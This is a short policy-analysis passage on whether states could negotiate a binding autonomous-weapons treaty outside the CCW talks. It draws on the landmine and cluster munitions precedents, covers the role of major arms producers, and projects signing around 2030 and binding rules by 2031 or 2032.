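A treaty made outside the Geneva talks could still be worthwhile if it attracted countries with large arms industries. The cluster munitions convention had more effect because Britain, France and Germany joined and destroyed their stocks. In November 2026 none of the three was pressing for a fully binding protocol on autonomous weapons. If they stayed out, the treaty would mostly bind countries that make few such weapons, though it could still govern what those countries buy and how their police behave. If they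 joined, it would need a clause, like the one in the cluster munitions convention, letting their soldiers fight alongside American forces that use banned weapons.

Supporters might weaken the CCW by leaving too early, and the new mandate gives them a reason to wait until the expert group reports in 2028. A weak result would not necessarily prevent a separate treaty, since Canada began the landmine process only five months after the CCW adopted its revised protocol. If willing states started straight after the CCW's annual meeting in 2028 and moved as quickly as the earlier negotiators, who took 14 to 22 months, they could sign a treaty in 2030. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties took effect 15 and 20 months after signing, so the first binding rules would probably apply in 2031 or 2032.
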